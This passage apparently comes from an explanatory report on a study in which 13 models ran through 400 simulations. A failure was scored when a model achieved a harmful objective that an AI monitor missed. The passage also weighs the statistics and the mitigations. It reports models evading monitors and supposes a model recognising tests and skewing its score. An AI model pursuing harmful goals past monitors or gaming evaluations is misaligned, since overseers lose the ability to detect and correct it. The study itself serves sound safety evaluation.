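The researchers then ran 13 models through 400 contained simulations. They counted a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and an AI monitor missed it. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, so capability alone didn't explain the results. When the researchers aimed extra training and monitoring at a model's weaknesses, its failure rate fell without much loss of general performance.

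With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95. That range treats the models as independent, but five of them belong to the Qwen family, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The correlation fell to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios as well as models. Some agreement is unsurprising because they built each scenario from the same aspects that the tests measure. Newer models have since replaced several of those they tested.

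Even a reliable score of this kind would predict how often a model fails, but not what it will do on a particular day. Before deploying its models, a company could still use the score to help decide which ones need tighter permissions or closer monitoring. However, a model that recognised the tests could make its score misleading.
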